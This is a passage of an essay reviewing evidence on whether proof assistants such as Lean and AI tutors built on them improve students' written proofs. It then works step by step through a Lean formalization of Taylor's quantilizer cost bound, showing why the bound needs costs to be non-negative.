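| Otte and colleagues, quiz grade | all 80 participants, by number of exercises done | | more exercises, higher grade, p ≈ 0.10 |

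Chance is unlikely to explain the Lean users' better results on the abundant numbers task. If the 13 valid proofs had been distributed at random among the 36 students, the seven Lean users would have had six or more of them only about once in 200 tries. But Thoma and Iannone don't claim that Lean caused the difference, since the workshop students had also spent more time on mathematics.

Thoma and Iannone say they can "reasonably exclude" the idea that the Lean users had arrived as higher achievers, because on a test in the second week the users averaged 7.8 and the others 7.1, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.10). That seems too quick, since with only 18 users a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. They also adjusted the exam comparison for this early test, but its correlation with the exam was just 0.23, so the adjustment can't have removed much of the difference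 between strong and weak students. Attendance at the workshops accounted for about 6% of the variation in exam scores.

The results of the Zurich interviews depend heavily on individual students. Ladina (a pseudonym), who had a degree in informatics and had formalized mathematics in Lean before the study, scored highest, with 39. Nuot, who hadn't used Lean, scored lowest, with 11. Without those two, the Lean users average 26.3 and the non-users 28.3.

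The choice of questions also mattered. Nearly three-quarters of the difference between the groups came from one question, which asked students to prove that a(b + c) = ab + ac from the axioms for natural numbers. The Lean students had played the Natural Number Game, which covers exactly this kind of proof. On a question about unions and intersections of sets, which the researchers expected to favour the other group, the two groups scored almost the same. The Lean students also knew the interviewer beforehand, and the other students seemed more nervous.

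The Zurich exam result appears stronger. A second test, which doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve, also found it significant (p = 0.04). To show that the groups started out equal, the researchers point to the first exercise sheet, where Lean users averaged 18.7 out of 20 and the others 18.2. But nearly everyone did well on that sheet, so it could hardly have separated the best students from the rest.

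Otte and colleagues had better controls, since their statistical model accounted for each student's school mathematics grade, pretest score, teacher and degree programme. In this model, doing one standard deviation more Waterproof exercises was associated with a quiz grade 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.11. That is compatible with no effect, and also with an effect of about 0.4, as large as the model's estimate for school grades. The quiz also came very early in the course, so the result is weak evidence about what a whole term of practice would do.

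The Utrecht paper suggests that students taking mathematics with computer science got higher grades by using Waterproof. The four active users on that programme averaged 8.0 out of 10, and the nine inactive students averaged 6.8. The control group included no students from the programme. A difference between such small groups justifies little more than repeating the comparison with more students.

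### Where transfer fails

Other teachers have found that skill with a proof assistant doesn't automatically carry over to proofs on paper. In *Theorem Provers as a Learning Tool in Theory of Computation*, Knobelsdorf, Frede and colleagues (2017) taught students to use Coq and found that the skill didn't transfer easily. They thought this was because a Coq proof looks so different from a written one. *Hazel Prover* (2026) describes the same problem when its designers first used their teaching tool in a class. It reports that students became more confident on paper after the designers made working in the tool more like writing by hand.

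Böhne and Kreitz (2018), two members of the Coq team, went on to teach the transfer from Coq to paper proofs directly. *Learning how to Prove* describes their course for computer science students at the University of Potsdam, which starts with Coq and then moves towards textbook proofs. They consider the move to textbook proofs the harder step, so students make it in stages. Students first comment on every line of a formal proof, then comment more loosely, and finally write proofs that keep the structure of the formal version.

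Tran Minh and colleagues report clear progress, though some problems remained. They also quote Böhne and Kreitz's warning that people greatly underestimate how difficult and valuable this transfer is. Böhne and Kreitz describe their article as mostly conceptual, so it is more useful as a lesson plan than as evidence that the plan works.

Students on Buzzard's module describe cases where what they learned in Lean carried over to proofs on paper and cases where it didn't. In *Interactive theorem provers for university mathematics*, Iannone and Thoma (2023) analysed 99 questionnaires and the opening parts of the same 37 interviews. Larry, a Lean user, said he had become better at noticing special cases. He would once have assumed that a prime was odd, forgetting 2, but now he caught the mistake easily. Another user, Luke, wrote a proof about greatest common divisors on paper and then in Lean,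 and discovered that he had needlessly restricted it to positive integers.

These habits are useful for someone writing about idealised agents, because theorems about such agents can easily depend on unstated assumptions. But Larry also said that in Lean he sometimes lost sight of the whole proof, because he just looked at the screen to see what he had to prove next. On paper, he has to keep track of that himself.

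Luke's experience suggests that too much formality too early can hinder a learner. He told Thoma that trying to make everything rigorous straight away had slowed him down, and that rigour was "always a retrospective thing". In the abundant numbers task, the only Lean user who failed to make progress was also called Luke, presumably the same student. He got stuck on notation for his sums and never tried an example. Writing out the divisors for n = 6 and k = 2 takes a few seconds and nearly shows how the proof works.

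At least eight of the students who gave detailed answers to Iannone and Thoma dismissed Lean because they saw no connection between it and proofs on paper. One compared it to doing mathematics in French. Students also commonly complained about Lean's syntax. Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and Milano (2025), in *Interactive Theorem Provers for Proof Education*, found similar problems when they studied students' experiences with Coq and compared proofs in Coq, in Lean and on paper. Complex syntax and unclear error messages can hinder learning, and the extra detail in formal proofs can affect how difficult students think a proof is. The study examined usability and did not measure transfer to proofs on paper, but these problems could explain why transfer might fail.

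Automation can leave students with too little practice at the steps it handles. One of the Zurich students said that Lean had given them something like "mathematical muscle memory" for starting standard proofs, such as showing that a function is injective. They had expected this to make them faster in the exam, but they spent most of their time on algebra and sums, which they were used to leaving to the `simp` tactic.

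The opposite problem also came up in Zurich, where one exercise was to show that if x² + 5y = y² + 5x, then x = y or x + y = 5. On paper, a student can rearrange the equation to (x − y)(x + y − 5) = 0 and finish in a line. Without stronger tactics, the researchers' Lean proof took more than twenty lines, most of them spent moving terms around. Writing that proof gives a student more practice with Lean's library than with algebra.

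Otte and colleagues expected Waterproof users to feel that they had received more feedback, because the program responds to every step. But in the final survey, active users were less satisfied with their feedback than the other students. The researchers suggest that these users may not have thought of hints and error messages as feedback. Students who wanted more feedback may also have been more likely to use Waterproof. Either way, a mentor can't assume that an apprentice who sees a hundred error messages a week feels well supported.

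In another small study, Hanna, Larvor and Yan watched three undergraduates prove a fact about double negation in Lean and found that the formal rules left the students free to take different routes. That is reassuring about working in Lean, but we can't infer from it what the students would have written on paper.

### Volunteers, extra hours and first-year students

Later papers tend to cite the positive findings without mentioning these difficulties. *LeanTutor* (2026), which presents an AI tutor that uses Lean behind the scenes to check students' proofs, cites Thoma and Iannone for the claim that tools like Lean have brought "unique benefits" to students learning proof. Thoma and Iannone called their study exploratory and said it was too small for general conclusions.

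The most serious problem is self-selection. Of about 300 students on Buzzard's module, 18 went to the workshops regularly. In Zurich, 12 of 78 students showed an interest, seven came and five stayed. These students chose to do extra mathematics in the evenings or on top of a busy first term, and kept going. They would probably have done better than average in the exam even without Lean.

When Iannone and Thoma asked other students why they hadn't engaged with Lean, 49 of the 99 said they didn't have time, about twice as many as blamed the language. One said he would probably try Lean if he ever caught up with his problem sheets, but he was falling further behind. So the comparison group included students who avoided Lean because they were already struggling.

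The Utrecht results show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Among students taking mathematics with physics, the five active Waterproof users averaged 7.2 out of ten on the quiz, less than half a point above the 6.75 averaged by the 14 physics students in the control group. The four inactive students in the active users' classes averaged 4.1, so a comparison with them alone would make Waterproof look worth three points. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that students who ignore an optional tool can be a poor guide to how its users would have done without it. The studies of Buzzard's module and the Zurich course had no comparison group except such students.

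This also weakens the argument that Otte and Commelin's teaching can't explain the more explicit proofs. If the inactive students were weaker to begin with, good teaching might have brought them up to the level of the control group. The researchers say that working with proof assistants has strongly influenced how both men teach, and that they can't easily separate that influence from the effect of Waterproof.

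Extra practice is the other obvious explanation, since a student who spends two more hours a week on proofs will probably improve, whether they write them in Lean or on paper. Buzzard's workshops had no time limit and sometimes ran late into the evening. The Zurich students got about ten extra sessions with a teacher, and Ladina also had individual meetings. None of the comparison students received the same amount of extra teaching on paper.

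It might still be fair to credit Lean with some of those hours if students find it so engaging that they practise more. Otte and colleagues tried to test this by asking students how long they had spent on the course and sending observers into two classes, but they found no clear difference. The survey couldn't have settled the question, because some students gave their hours per week and others gave their total for the course. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied every answer below 20 by eight.

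Even a well-established benefit for first-year students might not extend to apprentices in alignment theory. Many first-year students are still learning to introduce variables before using them, or to include words in their proofs. An apprentice with a mathematics degree probably does this already and has less to gain. They are more likely to write a definition that doesn't capture the intended idea, or a lemma that needs an unstated condition. Larry's experience with special cases suggests that Lean could help with the missing condition, but none of these studies asked students to invent a definition.

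On the other hand, apprentices would probably be working on a result they cared about, and they could practise for months. The students who got least from Lean were often those who couldn't spare the time to learn its syntax, which may not be a problem for an apprentice who has set aside a summer for research.

### What a randomized trial would need

There doesn't seem to be a randomized trial of whether proof assistants improve students' proofs on paper. A trial could recruit volunteers for extra sessions and randomly assign half to learn with Lean and half on paper, so that both groups included keen and reluctant students. Both groups would have the same teacher, exercises and hours. The paper group would also need feedback, because otherwise the trial might only show that some feedback is better than none.

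It would be better to assign students at random within each teacher's class than to assign whole classes. Assigning whole classes would be easier to organise, but with only the seven at Utrecht, one excellent teacher could decide the result.

The trial would also need many more students. If d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/d² students in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result. That comes to 64 per group for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and nearly 180 for a difference of 0.3.

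Those figures assume that everyone uses the tool they are assigned. The researchers should compare the groups as assigned, including students who give up, because dropping those students would reintroduce self-selection. But each student who never opens Lean reduces the average difference between the groups. If using the tool improves results by half a standard deviation and only half the group uses it, the average difference falls to a quarter of a standard deviation and the trial needs 256 students per group. If only 18 in 300 used it, which was the attendance rate at Buzzard's workshop, the trial would need almost 18,000 per group. So the trial would have to make the sessions a compulsory part of the course or recruit people who were already keen to attend.

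Both groups should then prove unfamiliar statements on paper, some soon after the sessions and others a few months later. The abundant numbers task would be a good choice, since it also shows whether students notice without prompting that the claim fails for k = 1. The graders shouldn't know which group a student was in. Thoma and Iannone partly did this by including a mathematician who knew nothing about the project among their three scorers. Hiding the group would be harder with Waterproof, because a line like "Indeed, 14 ∈ ℝ" shows that the student learned with it. Someone could rewrite such phrases before the graders check whether the proof is valid, and other readers could judge how clear the original was.

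It would be hard to find enough apprentices in alignment theory for a trial like this. A mentor could run a smaller experiment with one apprentice by choosing pairs of lemmas of similar difficulty and tossing a coin to decide which lemma in each pair the apprentice formalizes. The apprentice would spend the same time on the other lemma with pen and paper, then write up both proofs, and a colleague who didn't know which lemma had been formalized would mark them. A dozen pairs might show whether formalizing a lemma improves the written proof of that lemma. They wouldn't show whether the apprentice had become better at writing proofs in general, because any general improvement would help with both lemmas in a pair.

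## Keeping the tool from doing the learner's thinking

Learners can skip work in Lean that they would have to do when writing a proof on paper. They can get a proof accepted by trying tactics until one succeeds, leaving the hard part to an automatic tactic, or asking an AI system to write the whole proof.

A wrong guess in Lean wastes little time or effort. Suppose a learner proving that the sum of two even numbers is even has reached 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) and can't remember the distributive law. They can try the automatic tactics they know of until they reach `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers and closes the goal. This hardly matters if they already know school algebra, but it does if that step is the one they were meant to be practising. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* lists this among the drawbacks of teaching with proof assistants, since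 built-in tactics may solve subgoals that students can't do by hand.

A program can search in the same way. The tutoring system in *LeanTutor* looks for a student's next step by asking a language model for twelve tactics. It discards any that Lean rejects or that lead back to an earlier goal, then repeats this from those that remain, up to eight steps deep. *LeanTutor* reports that this depth was enough for most of its proofs, which come from the Natural Number Game.

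Guessing is even easier when the tool offers buttons. *Hazel Prover* cites a study by Marie Kerjean and colleagues on the use of proof assistants with first-year students in France. Of the students using one tool built for teaching, 21% said they could complete some exercises by clicking at random, without understanding anything.

### Clicking a step and typing it

Hazel Prover, a teaching tool from the University of Michigan, had a worse version of this problem, and its designers changed the tool to fix it. Students use it to prove facts about short programs. For example, the function `echo` repeats every element of a list, so [3, 5] becomes [3, 3, 5, 5], and the student has to prove that `echo` doubles the length of any list.

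The proof is by induction. In the second case, the student assumes the claim for a list `us` and proves it for `u :: us`, which is `us` with the element `u` added at the front.

```text
length(echo(u :: us))
  = length(u :: u :: echo(us))     definition of echo
  = length(echo(us)) + 1 + 1       definition of length, twice
  = 2 * length(us) + 1 + 1         the assumption about us
  = 2 * (length(us) + 1)           algebra
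  = 2 * length(u :: us)            definition of length
```

In the first version, the tool highlighted every expression it could evaluate, and the student double-clicked one to replace it with its value. A student could therefore get from the first line to the second without knowing what `echo` does. In the second version, the student had to select `echo(u :: us)`, type `u :: u :: echo(us)` themselves and ask the tool to check it.

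The designers tried the two versions in consecutive semesters, with the same instructor but different kinds of class.

| | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 25 advanced undergraduates | 16 graduate students |
| Evaluating an expression | double-click it | type the result |
| Introduction to the tool | demonstration in a lecture | short written description |
| Inductions set as homework | 3 | 4 |
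| "Could finish by clicking randomly" | 48% of 21 who answered | 15% of 13 who answered |

Both classes later took an exam on paper with the same four-part induction question, which asked them to state the property to prove, prove the base case, state the inductive hypothesis and prove the inductive step. The four previous undergraduate classes had practised on paper. The autumn class did worse than all of them on every part, except that one earlier class did no better on the first part. Many autumn students also left the inductive step blank. The winter class's scores and number of blank answers were back in the usual range.

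The researchers conclude that typing the steps improved transfer. That is plausible, but graduate students might have done better anyway. The researchers reply that the graduate students weren't substantially stronger on other questions common to both exams. The winter class also had an extra induction to practise on, which the paper doesn't discuss as a possible explanation. The autumn question may have been harder than the ones earlier classes answered, but that can't explain why the winter class did better on the same question.

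The survey figures come from even fewer people, about ten of 21 students in the autumn and two of 13 in the winter. If the two classes had been alike, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. The results on confidence were also mixed. Fewer winter students disagreed that using the tool had made them more confident without it, but slightly fewer agreed as well.

Records of what students did in the tool give a better idea of what went wrong. A third of the autumn students deleted an evaluation step they had made in the base case of the first induction, and half did so in the second induction. Replays showed that they had usually chosen the right step but didn't trust it. No winter student deleted one. The winter students had more reason to keep a step because typing it took more effort than clicking, but they had also needed to work out what it should be.

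Some of the trial and error was useful. In the first exercise, 44% of the autumn students started a second induction inside the first before using the inductive hypothesis. This fell to 28% in the second exercise and zero in the third. The tool never displayed a warning about this, but the students seem to have learned that it led nowhere.

Even the improved version only brought exam results back to about the level of earlier classes that did their homework on paper. That is still useful because students got instant feedback and nobody had to mark each attempt by hand.

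The designers kept some of the automation. The course assumed students could already do algebra, so it let them rewrite an expression using any valid algebra and had a separate program check the result. That program treated functions like `echo` as unknown symbols, so it couldn't prove the whole theorem for them. An apprentice could likewise automate the steps they have already mastered and do by hand the ones they are trying to learn.

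### When an AI system writes the proof

An AI system can also choose the tactics and plan the proof. Guo and colleagues tested this on undergraduate mathematics with LeanSide, a tool they built for an advanced linear algebra course. Language models wrote Lean proofs of the main steps in the exercises in advance, and faster, weaker models then used those proofs to check students' work. LeanSide accepted 980 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully into Lean.

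The researchers had tested this collection on proofs from past exams and added to it whenever LeanSide failed, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how a model would do alone on a new exercise. However, a student needs only one proof and can use a stronger model and wait longer. Guo and colleagues chose their models for speed and cost, and note that recent commercial systems have higher reported success rates. In research mathematics, AI systems already write all the Lean code in the Tau Ceti library.

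An accepted file no longer shows that the person who submitted it can prove the theorem. A valid proof may be all that a community project needs from a contributor, but a mentor who wants to know what an apprentice has learned needs another way to find out, and asking how the proof was made would help.

Most apprentices aren't working for a grade, so they have little reason to pretend that an AI system's proof is their own. But they can easily read a proof, agree with each line and wrongly conclude that they could have written it.

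Learners still don't need to write every lemma by hand. *Hazel Prover* suggests that more automation could let students attempt problems that require more planning, and that planning proofs and writing specifications may become more valuable than producing simple proofs. An apprentice might reasonably leave a routine lemma to an AI system and spend the afternoon on a definition. But *Hazel Prover* also notes that without the paper exam, its designers might never have noticed how little thought their first version required.

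### AI tutors with Lean behind them

A tutor has to help students without doing the work for them. LeanTutor and LeanSide let students work without learning Lean, but students must rely on a language model to translate their prose into Lean.

LeanTutor translates one step at a time and runs Lean after each. If the only error is that the proof is unfinished, it treats the step as correct and moves on. If Lean reports any other error, it treats the step as the student's mistake and searches for a tactic that would lead to a complete proof. A language model then uses the error message and the new tactic to describe the mistake, give a hint and suggest an explicit next step.

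Its designers tested it on 371 proofs they wrote based on the Natural Number Game. Given a teacher's solution for reference, the model correctly translated 57% of the steps in correct proofs, but only 18% of those proofs in full. Without that solution, the figures were 33% and 7%. The solution helped mostly when the student had followed it. When a step needed a tactic the teacher hadn't used, the model got it right 32% of the time, so a student with an original approach would have received the worst feedback.

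The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and a current model would probably translate far more accurately. With any model, though, a Lean error can come from either a bad translation or a bad proof. The designers acknowledge that LeanTutor may therefore attribute the translator's mistakes to the student, although they found few such cases in spot checks.

The feedback was somewhat better with Lean than without it. On 21 incorrect proofs, two graduate students gave LeanTutor's hints an average of 3.7 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.1 for the same language model on its own. For identifying the error, both averaged 3.4. These results make sense because Lean can confirm that a next step works but can't explain what the student was thinking. The test included only proofs that LeanTutor had translated successfully, so its hints would probably score lower in practice.

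LeanSide checks more carefully whether it has understood the student. It works in four stages, all of which use language models:

1. It resolves ambiguous wording and splits the student's proof into small claims.
2. It writes each claim as a Lean lemma, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
3. It tries to prove the lemmas, then to combine them into a proof of the theorem.
4. It translates the lemmas and any error messages back into ordinary language, without looking at what the student wrote.

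The student then sees the translated claims beside the original ones and can say whether they match. Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 two-hour sessions, and two researchers who knew the course compared the proofs with the Lean versions.

LeanSide changed the meaning of 22 of the 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. In a typical mistake, the student left out a transpose and so multiplied matrices whose dimensions didn't match. Lean rejects even the statement of such a claim. LeanSide was instructed to preserve students' mistakes, but it also kept revising each statement until Lean accepted it, which often corrected the mistake. It could then prove the corrected claim and mark the student's incorrect step green.

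Students recognized 83% of the unfaithful translations, and 11 of their revisions began when they noticed that LeanSide had silently corrected something. But they tended to look first at steps with error messages, and in three cases they missed a mistranslation and then made unproductive changes.

LeanSide also reported errors in 11 of the 56 completely correct proofs and called another four incomplete, often when the student had used an unusual strategy or hadn't stated a matrix's dimensions. One student submitted the same partial proof twice and got a baffling message about a "conjugate transpose" the first time and a useful hint the second. Avigad's students liked Lean because they knew the rules, and a tutor like this is less predictable.

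LeanSide's help could also give away the argument. If a student wrote the conclusion as the last step with little before it, LeanSide could sometimes prove it and warn that the step was too large. The warning listed the missing reasoning, and students found they could use it to fill in their proofs. One student liked a hint because "It tells me how to do it."

A green mark didn't always mean the student understood the step. One student whose steps had all passed said, "it is correct, but I don't know how it is correct." Another looked at the Lean code and found that one of their steps was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason they had in mind. A third learned that LeanSide had proved a step by assuming the conclusion of the whole exercise.

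Of the 87 revisions that students made after feedback, 52 moved the proof forward. The study didn't test what they could prove later without LeanSide. After the first Hazel Prover class, that seems important to check.

### Making the learner do the work

The evidence for restricting automation comes mainly from Hazel Prover, and it supports making learners write the intermediate steps themselves. In ordinary Lean, they can do this with `calc`, which sets out a calculation as a chain of equations. Here is the end of the proof about even numbers, written with `calc`.

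```lean
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  calc m + n = 2 * a + 2 * b := by rw [ha, hb]
    _ = 2 * (a + b) := by rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

A learner who writes out a calculation line by line has to decide what each expression becomes before Lean checks it, even if they use `omega` to justify every line. With other tactics, they can write down the goal they expect before looking at the display. If they use `simp`, typing `simp?` instead makes Lean list the facts it used.

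A teacher can also delay automation until students know what it replaces. In a 2022 article in the *Gazette* of the Société Mathématique de France, Kerjean and colleagues describe a French course that did this with Coq. Students proved almost everything in detail until the last session, when the teachers introduced a tactic that proves simple equalities and inequalities. By then the class had reached limits of sequences, and very few students could keep up. The teachers blamed the pace and a shortage of time, so the course is a weak test of the method. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* also points out that restricting tactics doesn't teach clear writing.

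Writing the proof on paper afterwards is a more direct way to practise that. Massot's course at Orsay, which the same article describes, includes five or six short written assignments as well as the work in Lean. In the 2022 exam, students had to prove in Lean, and then on paper, that a uniformly continuous function maps Cauchy sequences to Cauchy sequences. A sequence is Cauchy if its terms eventually stay within any given distance of one another. A function f is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) and f(y) are within ε of each other whenever x and y are within δ of each other.

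The hard part is using these facts in the right order. The student starts with ε, gets δ from the function, and then applies the Cauchy property to δ rather than ε. In Lean, 68% of the students succeeded, while 58% earned at least three-quarters of the marks for the same proof on paper.

Those results are encouraging, particularly because students first met uniform continuity in the exam. But they wrote the paper version after working on the proof in Lean, so the exam didn't test whether they could have found the proof on paper alone. At least one student in ten succeeded in Lean but didn't reach that mark on paper, and a mentor who had seen only the Lean files would have missed this. An apprentice who wants a harder test could wait a few days and then write the proof without opening the file.

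Asking the apprentice to explain the proof aloud should reveal other gaps. *Hazel Prover* cites earlier research that found students can often correct a proof after feedback but fail to explain why it needed correcting. That supports asking for an explanation, although it doesn't show that giving one improves later proofs. To study students' reasoning, Guo and colleagues had them talk through each proof before submitting it, but didn't compare them with students who stayed silent. A mentor can ask why the apprentice chose a particular witness, or what the proof would look like without one of its lemmas. These questions work just as well if an AI system wrote the file.

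The apprentice can also change one assumption and predict what will fail. In the theorem below, `A a` means that a belongs to the set A, and `hf` is the assumption that f is injective, which means it never gives two different inputs the same value. The theorem is that if f(x) equals f(a) for some a in A, then x is in A.

```lean
theorem mem_of_same_value (X Y : Type) (f : X → Y) (A : X → Prop)
    (hf : ∀ a b, f a = f b → a = b) (x : X)
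    (h : ∃ a, A a ∧ f a = f x) : A x := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha, hax⟩ := h   -- ha : A a, hax : f a = f x
  have e := hf a x hax       -- e : a = x
  rw [← e]                   -- A a
  exact ha                   -- no goals
```

Before deleting `hf`, the learner should predict which line will fail and whether the theorem will still be true. The `have` line fails because it uses `hf` to conclude that a = x. This shows only that this proof needs injectivity, so the learner has to find a counterexample to show that the theorem needs it too. One is f(x) = x² with A = {1}, since f(−1) = f(1) but −1 isn't in A. If a single automatic tactic had proved the theorem, deleting `hf` would have broken that one line, and the learner would have learned much less from the failure.

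Frédéric Le Roux used a similar exercise in a workshop at Sorbonne University, with a graphical interface to Lean. He asked students whether applying a function to a set, then taking every input that the function maps into the result, always gives back the original set. They tried to prove both the true and the false parts in the tool, then drew counterexamples. He chose open questions and drawings so that students wouldn't just manipulate symbols, but he didn't measure whether this worked. The exercise seems especially suitable for alignment theory, where an apprentice could drop an assumption from a theorem about shutdown and try to describe an agent that violates the conclusion.

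## Formalizing a result from alignment theory, step by step

A first formalization should be a result with a short proof and definitions that people already agree on. Otherwise the learner has to learn Lean, invent definitions and find a proof all at once, and won't know which of these is causing the trouble. Jessica Taylor's bound on the cost of quantilizers is a good choice. The proof takes two lines on paper, but it depends on an assumption that is easy to leave out.

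### The result on paper

Taylor wrote about quantilizers for a 2016 workshop while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment theory. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility can do great harm if its utility function omits something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

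A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top ones that together have probability q under γ, and picks one of those at random in proportion to γ.

Suppose there are ten actions, each with probability 0.1 under γ, and q = 0.2. The quantilizer takes each of the best two with probability 0.5 and never takes the others. So no action is more than five times as likely as it was under γ. In general, if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

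Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function doesn't count. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives Taylor's bound:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of acting according to γ. If one of the two best actions has a cost of 10 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1 under γ and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the quantilizer. The bound is also 5, so no smaller multiple of γ's expected cost would work.

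People can use this guarantee without knowing which actions are costly, but they need a γ with low expected cost. MIRI warns that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of γ.

### Listing the assumptions

MIRI's summary gives the bound in words: a quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs at most ten times as much as γ. It doesn't mention any condition on the cost. To find the conditions, the apprentice has to list what each step of the proof uses and any assumptions built into the definitions.

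- There are finitely many actions, so the sums exist.
- γ is a probability distribution.
- q is greater than 0 and at most 1.
- Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.
- c(a) ≥ 0 for every action a, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

The inequality for Q needs a precise definition of a quantilizer, including what happens when the best fraction ends partway through an action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives one. Actions above the cutoff get probability γ(a)/q, the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, and actions below it get none. If the best two actions each have probability 0.15 under γ and q = 0.2, the best gets 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 and the second gets the remaining 0.25.

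Even this definition has a gap. Carey identifies the action at the cutoff by its utility, but several actions can have the same utility. If all ten actions in the example are equally good, any of them qualifies. Choosing the one at the top of the list leaves nothing above it, so it gets probability 1, but the inequality allows at most 0.5. Carey's proof shows that the cutoff is meant to be where the accumulated probability reaches q. A human reader would probably assume this without noticing, but someone writing the definition in Lean has to fix it before they can prove the inequality.

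### Finding what Mathlib has

When Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind formalized a theorem about AI safety, he wrote his own type for probability distributions with finitely many possible outcomes, so that every average is a finite sum. Mathlib's type for discrete distributions, `PMF`, looks like the natural way to represent γ and Q, but when he used it, he kept having to prove that averages exist (Irving, 2023, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*). He wasn't completely confident in the decision to write his own type, and said it was partly a learning exercise.

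For the quantilizer bound, it's simpler still to treat γ, Q and c as functions from a finite set of actions to the real numbers. Giving c a type that contains only non-negative numbers would remove the need to prove that c(a) ≥ 0, but a reader could easily overlook the condition, so a beginner should probably write it out as an assumption.

The proof also needs two facts from Mathlib. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by a non-negative number preserves it (`mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right`), and if each term of one sum is at most the matching term of another, the first sum is at most the second (`Finset.sum_le_sum`). Lemma names describe their statements, so with practice people can often guess the names, and `exact?` can find many of the rest.

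### The formal statement

```lean
import Mathlib

variable {A : Type} [Fintype A]

structure IsQuantilizer (γ U : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) (Q : A → ℝ) : Prop where
  nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ Q a
  total : ∑ a, Q a = 1
  cap : ∀ a, Q a ≤ γ a / q
  best_first : ∀ a b, U a < U b → 0 < Q a → Q b = γ b / q

theorem quantilizer_bound (γ U c Q : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hQ : IsQuantilizer γ U q Q) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ 1 / q * ∑ a, γ a * c a := by
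  sorry
```

Here `A` is the set of actions, `Fintype A` makes it finite, and `U` is the utility function. The conditions `nonneg` and `total` make Q a probability distribution, and `cap` is the inequality from the paper proof. The last condition, `best_first`, requires that if the quantilizer ever takes action a, every action with higher utility has as much probability as `cap` permits.

These conditions describe the same behaviour as Carey's formula, except that tied actions at the cutoff can share the remaining probability in any way. They also avoid sorting the actions, which would make the Lean version much longer. However, `cap` is now part of the definition, whereas Carey proves it from the formula. Including it in the definition is reasonable only if real quantilizers meet that definition, so the apprentice should check the ten-action example and ideally prove that a suitable Q exists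 for every distribution γ and every q in the allowed range.

The theorem leaves out two assumptions from the list, that γ adds up to 1 and that q lies between 0 and 1, because the proof doesn't use them. A theorem with fewer assumptions still covers every case of the original.

### Splitting the proof and filling it in

The paper proof has two parts, an inequality for each action and a sum over all actions. The learner can write the sum first and use `sorry` as a placeholder for the proof of the inequality.

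```lean
  have per_action : ∀ a, Q a * c a ≤ 1 / q * (γ a * c a) := by
    sorry
  rw [Finset.mul_sum]     -- moves 1 / q inside the sum
  exact Finset.sum_le_sum (fun a _ => per_action a)
```

Once Lean accepts this outline, only the inequality for a single action remains. These lines replace its `sorry`:

```lean
    intro a
    calc Q a * c a
        ≤ γ a / q * c a := mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (hQ.cap a) (hc a)
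      _ = 1 / q * (γ a * c a) := by ring
```

The first line of the calculation multiplies the `cap` inequality by c(a), using `hc` to show that c(a) isn't negative. The `ring` tactic handles the algebra.

### What happens without the missing assumption

If the apprentice had worked from the prose summary and left out `hc`, the statement would have looked fine and the outline would still have compiled. The problem would have appeared only when they tried to multiply by c(a).

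```lean
    intro a
    have h : Q a * c a ≤ γ a / q * c a := by
      apply mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (hQ.cap a)
      -- goal: 0 ≤ c a
```

None of the assumptions concern c, so the apprentice can't close this goal and should look for a counterexample with a negative cost. If one action outside the top two has a cost of −10 and the other nine have a cost of 0, the expected cost is −1 under γ and 0 for the quantilizer, which never takes that action. The bound would then require 0 ≤ −5, so the theorem is false without some condition on the cost.

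If one of the top two actions had a cost of −10 instead, the inequality would still hold, because both sides would equal −5. The proof needs c(a) ≥ 0 only for actions with less probability than `cap` permits. A learner could prove the more general theorem that assumes only this, but it would be harder to use, because anyone applying it would need to know which actions those were.

A negative cost is a benefit that the utility function doesn't count. People might do many useful things that the designer forgot to reward, and a quantilizer could stop doing them. So the missing assumption is a substantial one, that everything the designer left out of the utility function is harmful or neutral.

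Carey works out what remains of the guarantee when this isn't true. If no cost is below −b, then c(a) + b is never negative, and applying Taylor's bound to it gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) + b(1/q − 1).

In the counterexample, b = 10 and the right side is −5 + 40 = 35. This guarantee is weak, but it can't be improved. If the eight lower actions cost −10 each and the top two cost 35 each, the average under γ is still −1 and the quantilizer's expected cost is exactly 35. Carey shows that if costs can be negative without limit, only copying γ exactly gives any guarantee. Proving the weaker bound in Lean is a good second exercise, because the proof does use the facts that Q and γ each sum to 1.

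A correct theorem may still be a poor guide to practice. Carey trained approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, and on all three they beat systems that simply maximized the stated reward. The guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than a system that imitated human play. They did best at a hopping task, where the guarantee didn't apply. The trained systems had only samples from γ and only approximated Q, and a Lean proof about exact quantilizers can't show how much those differences matter.

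### Irving's formalization of debate

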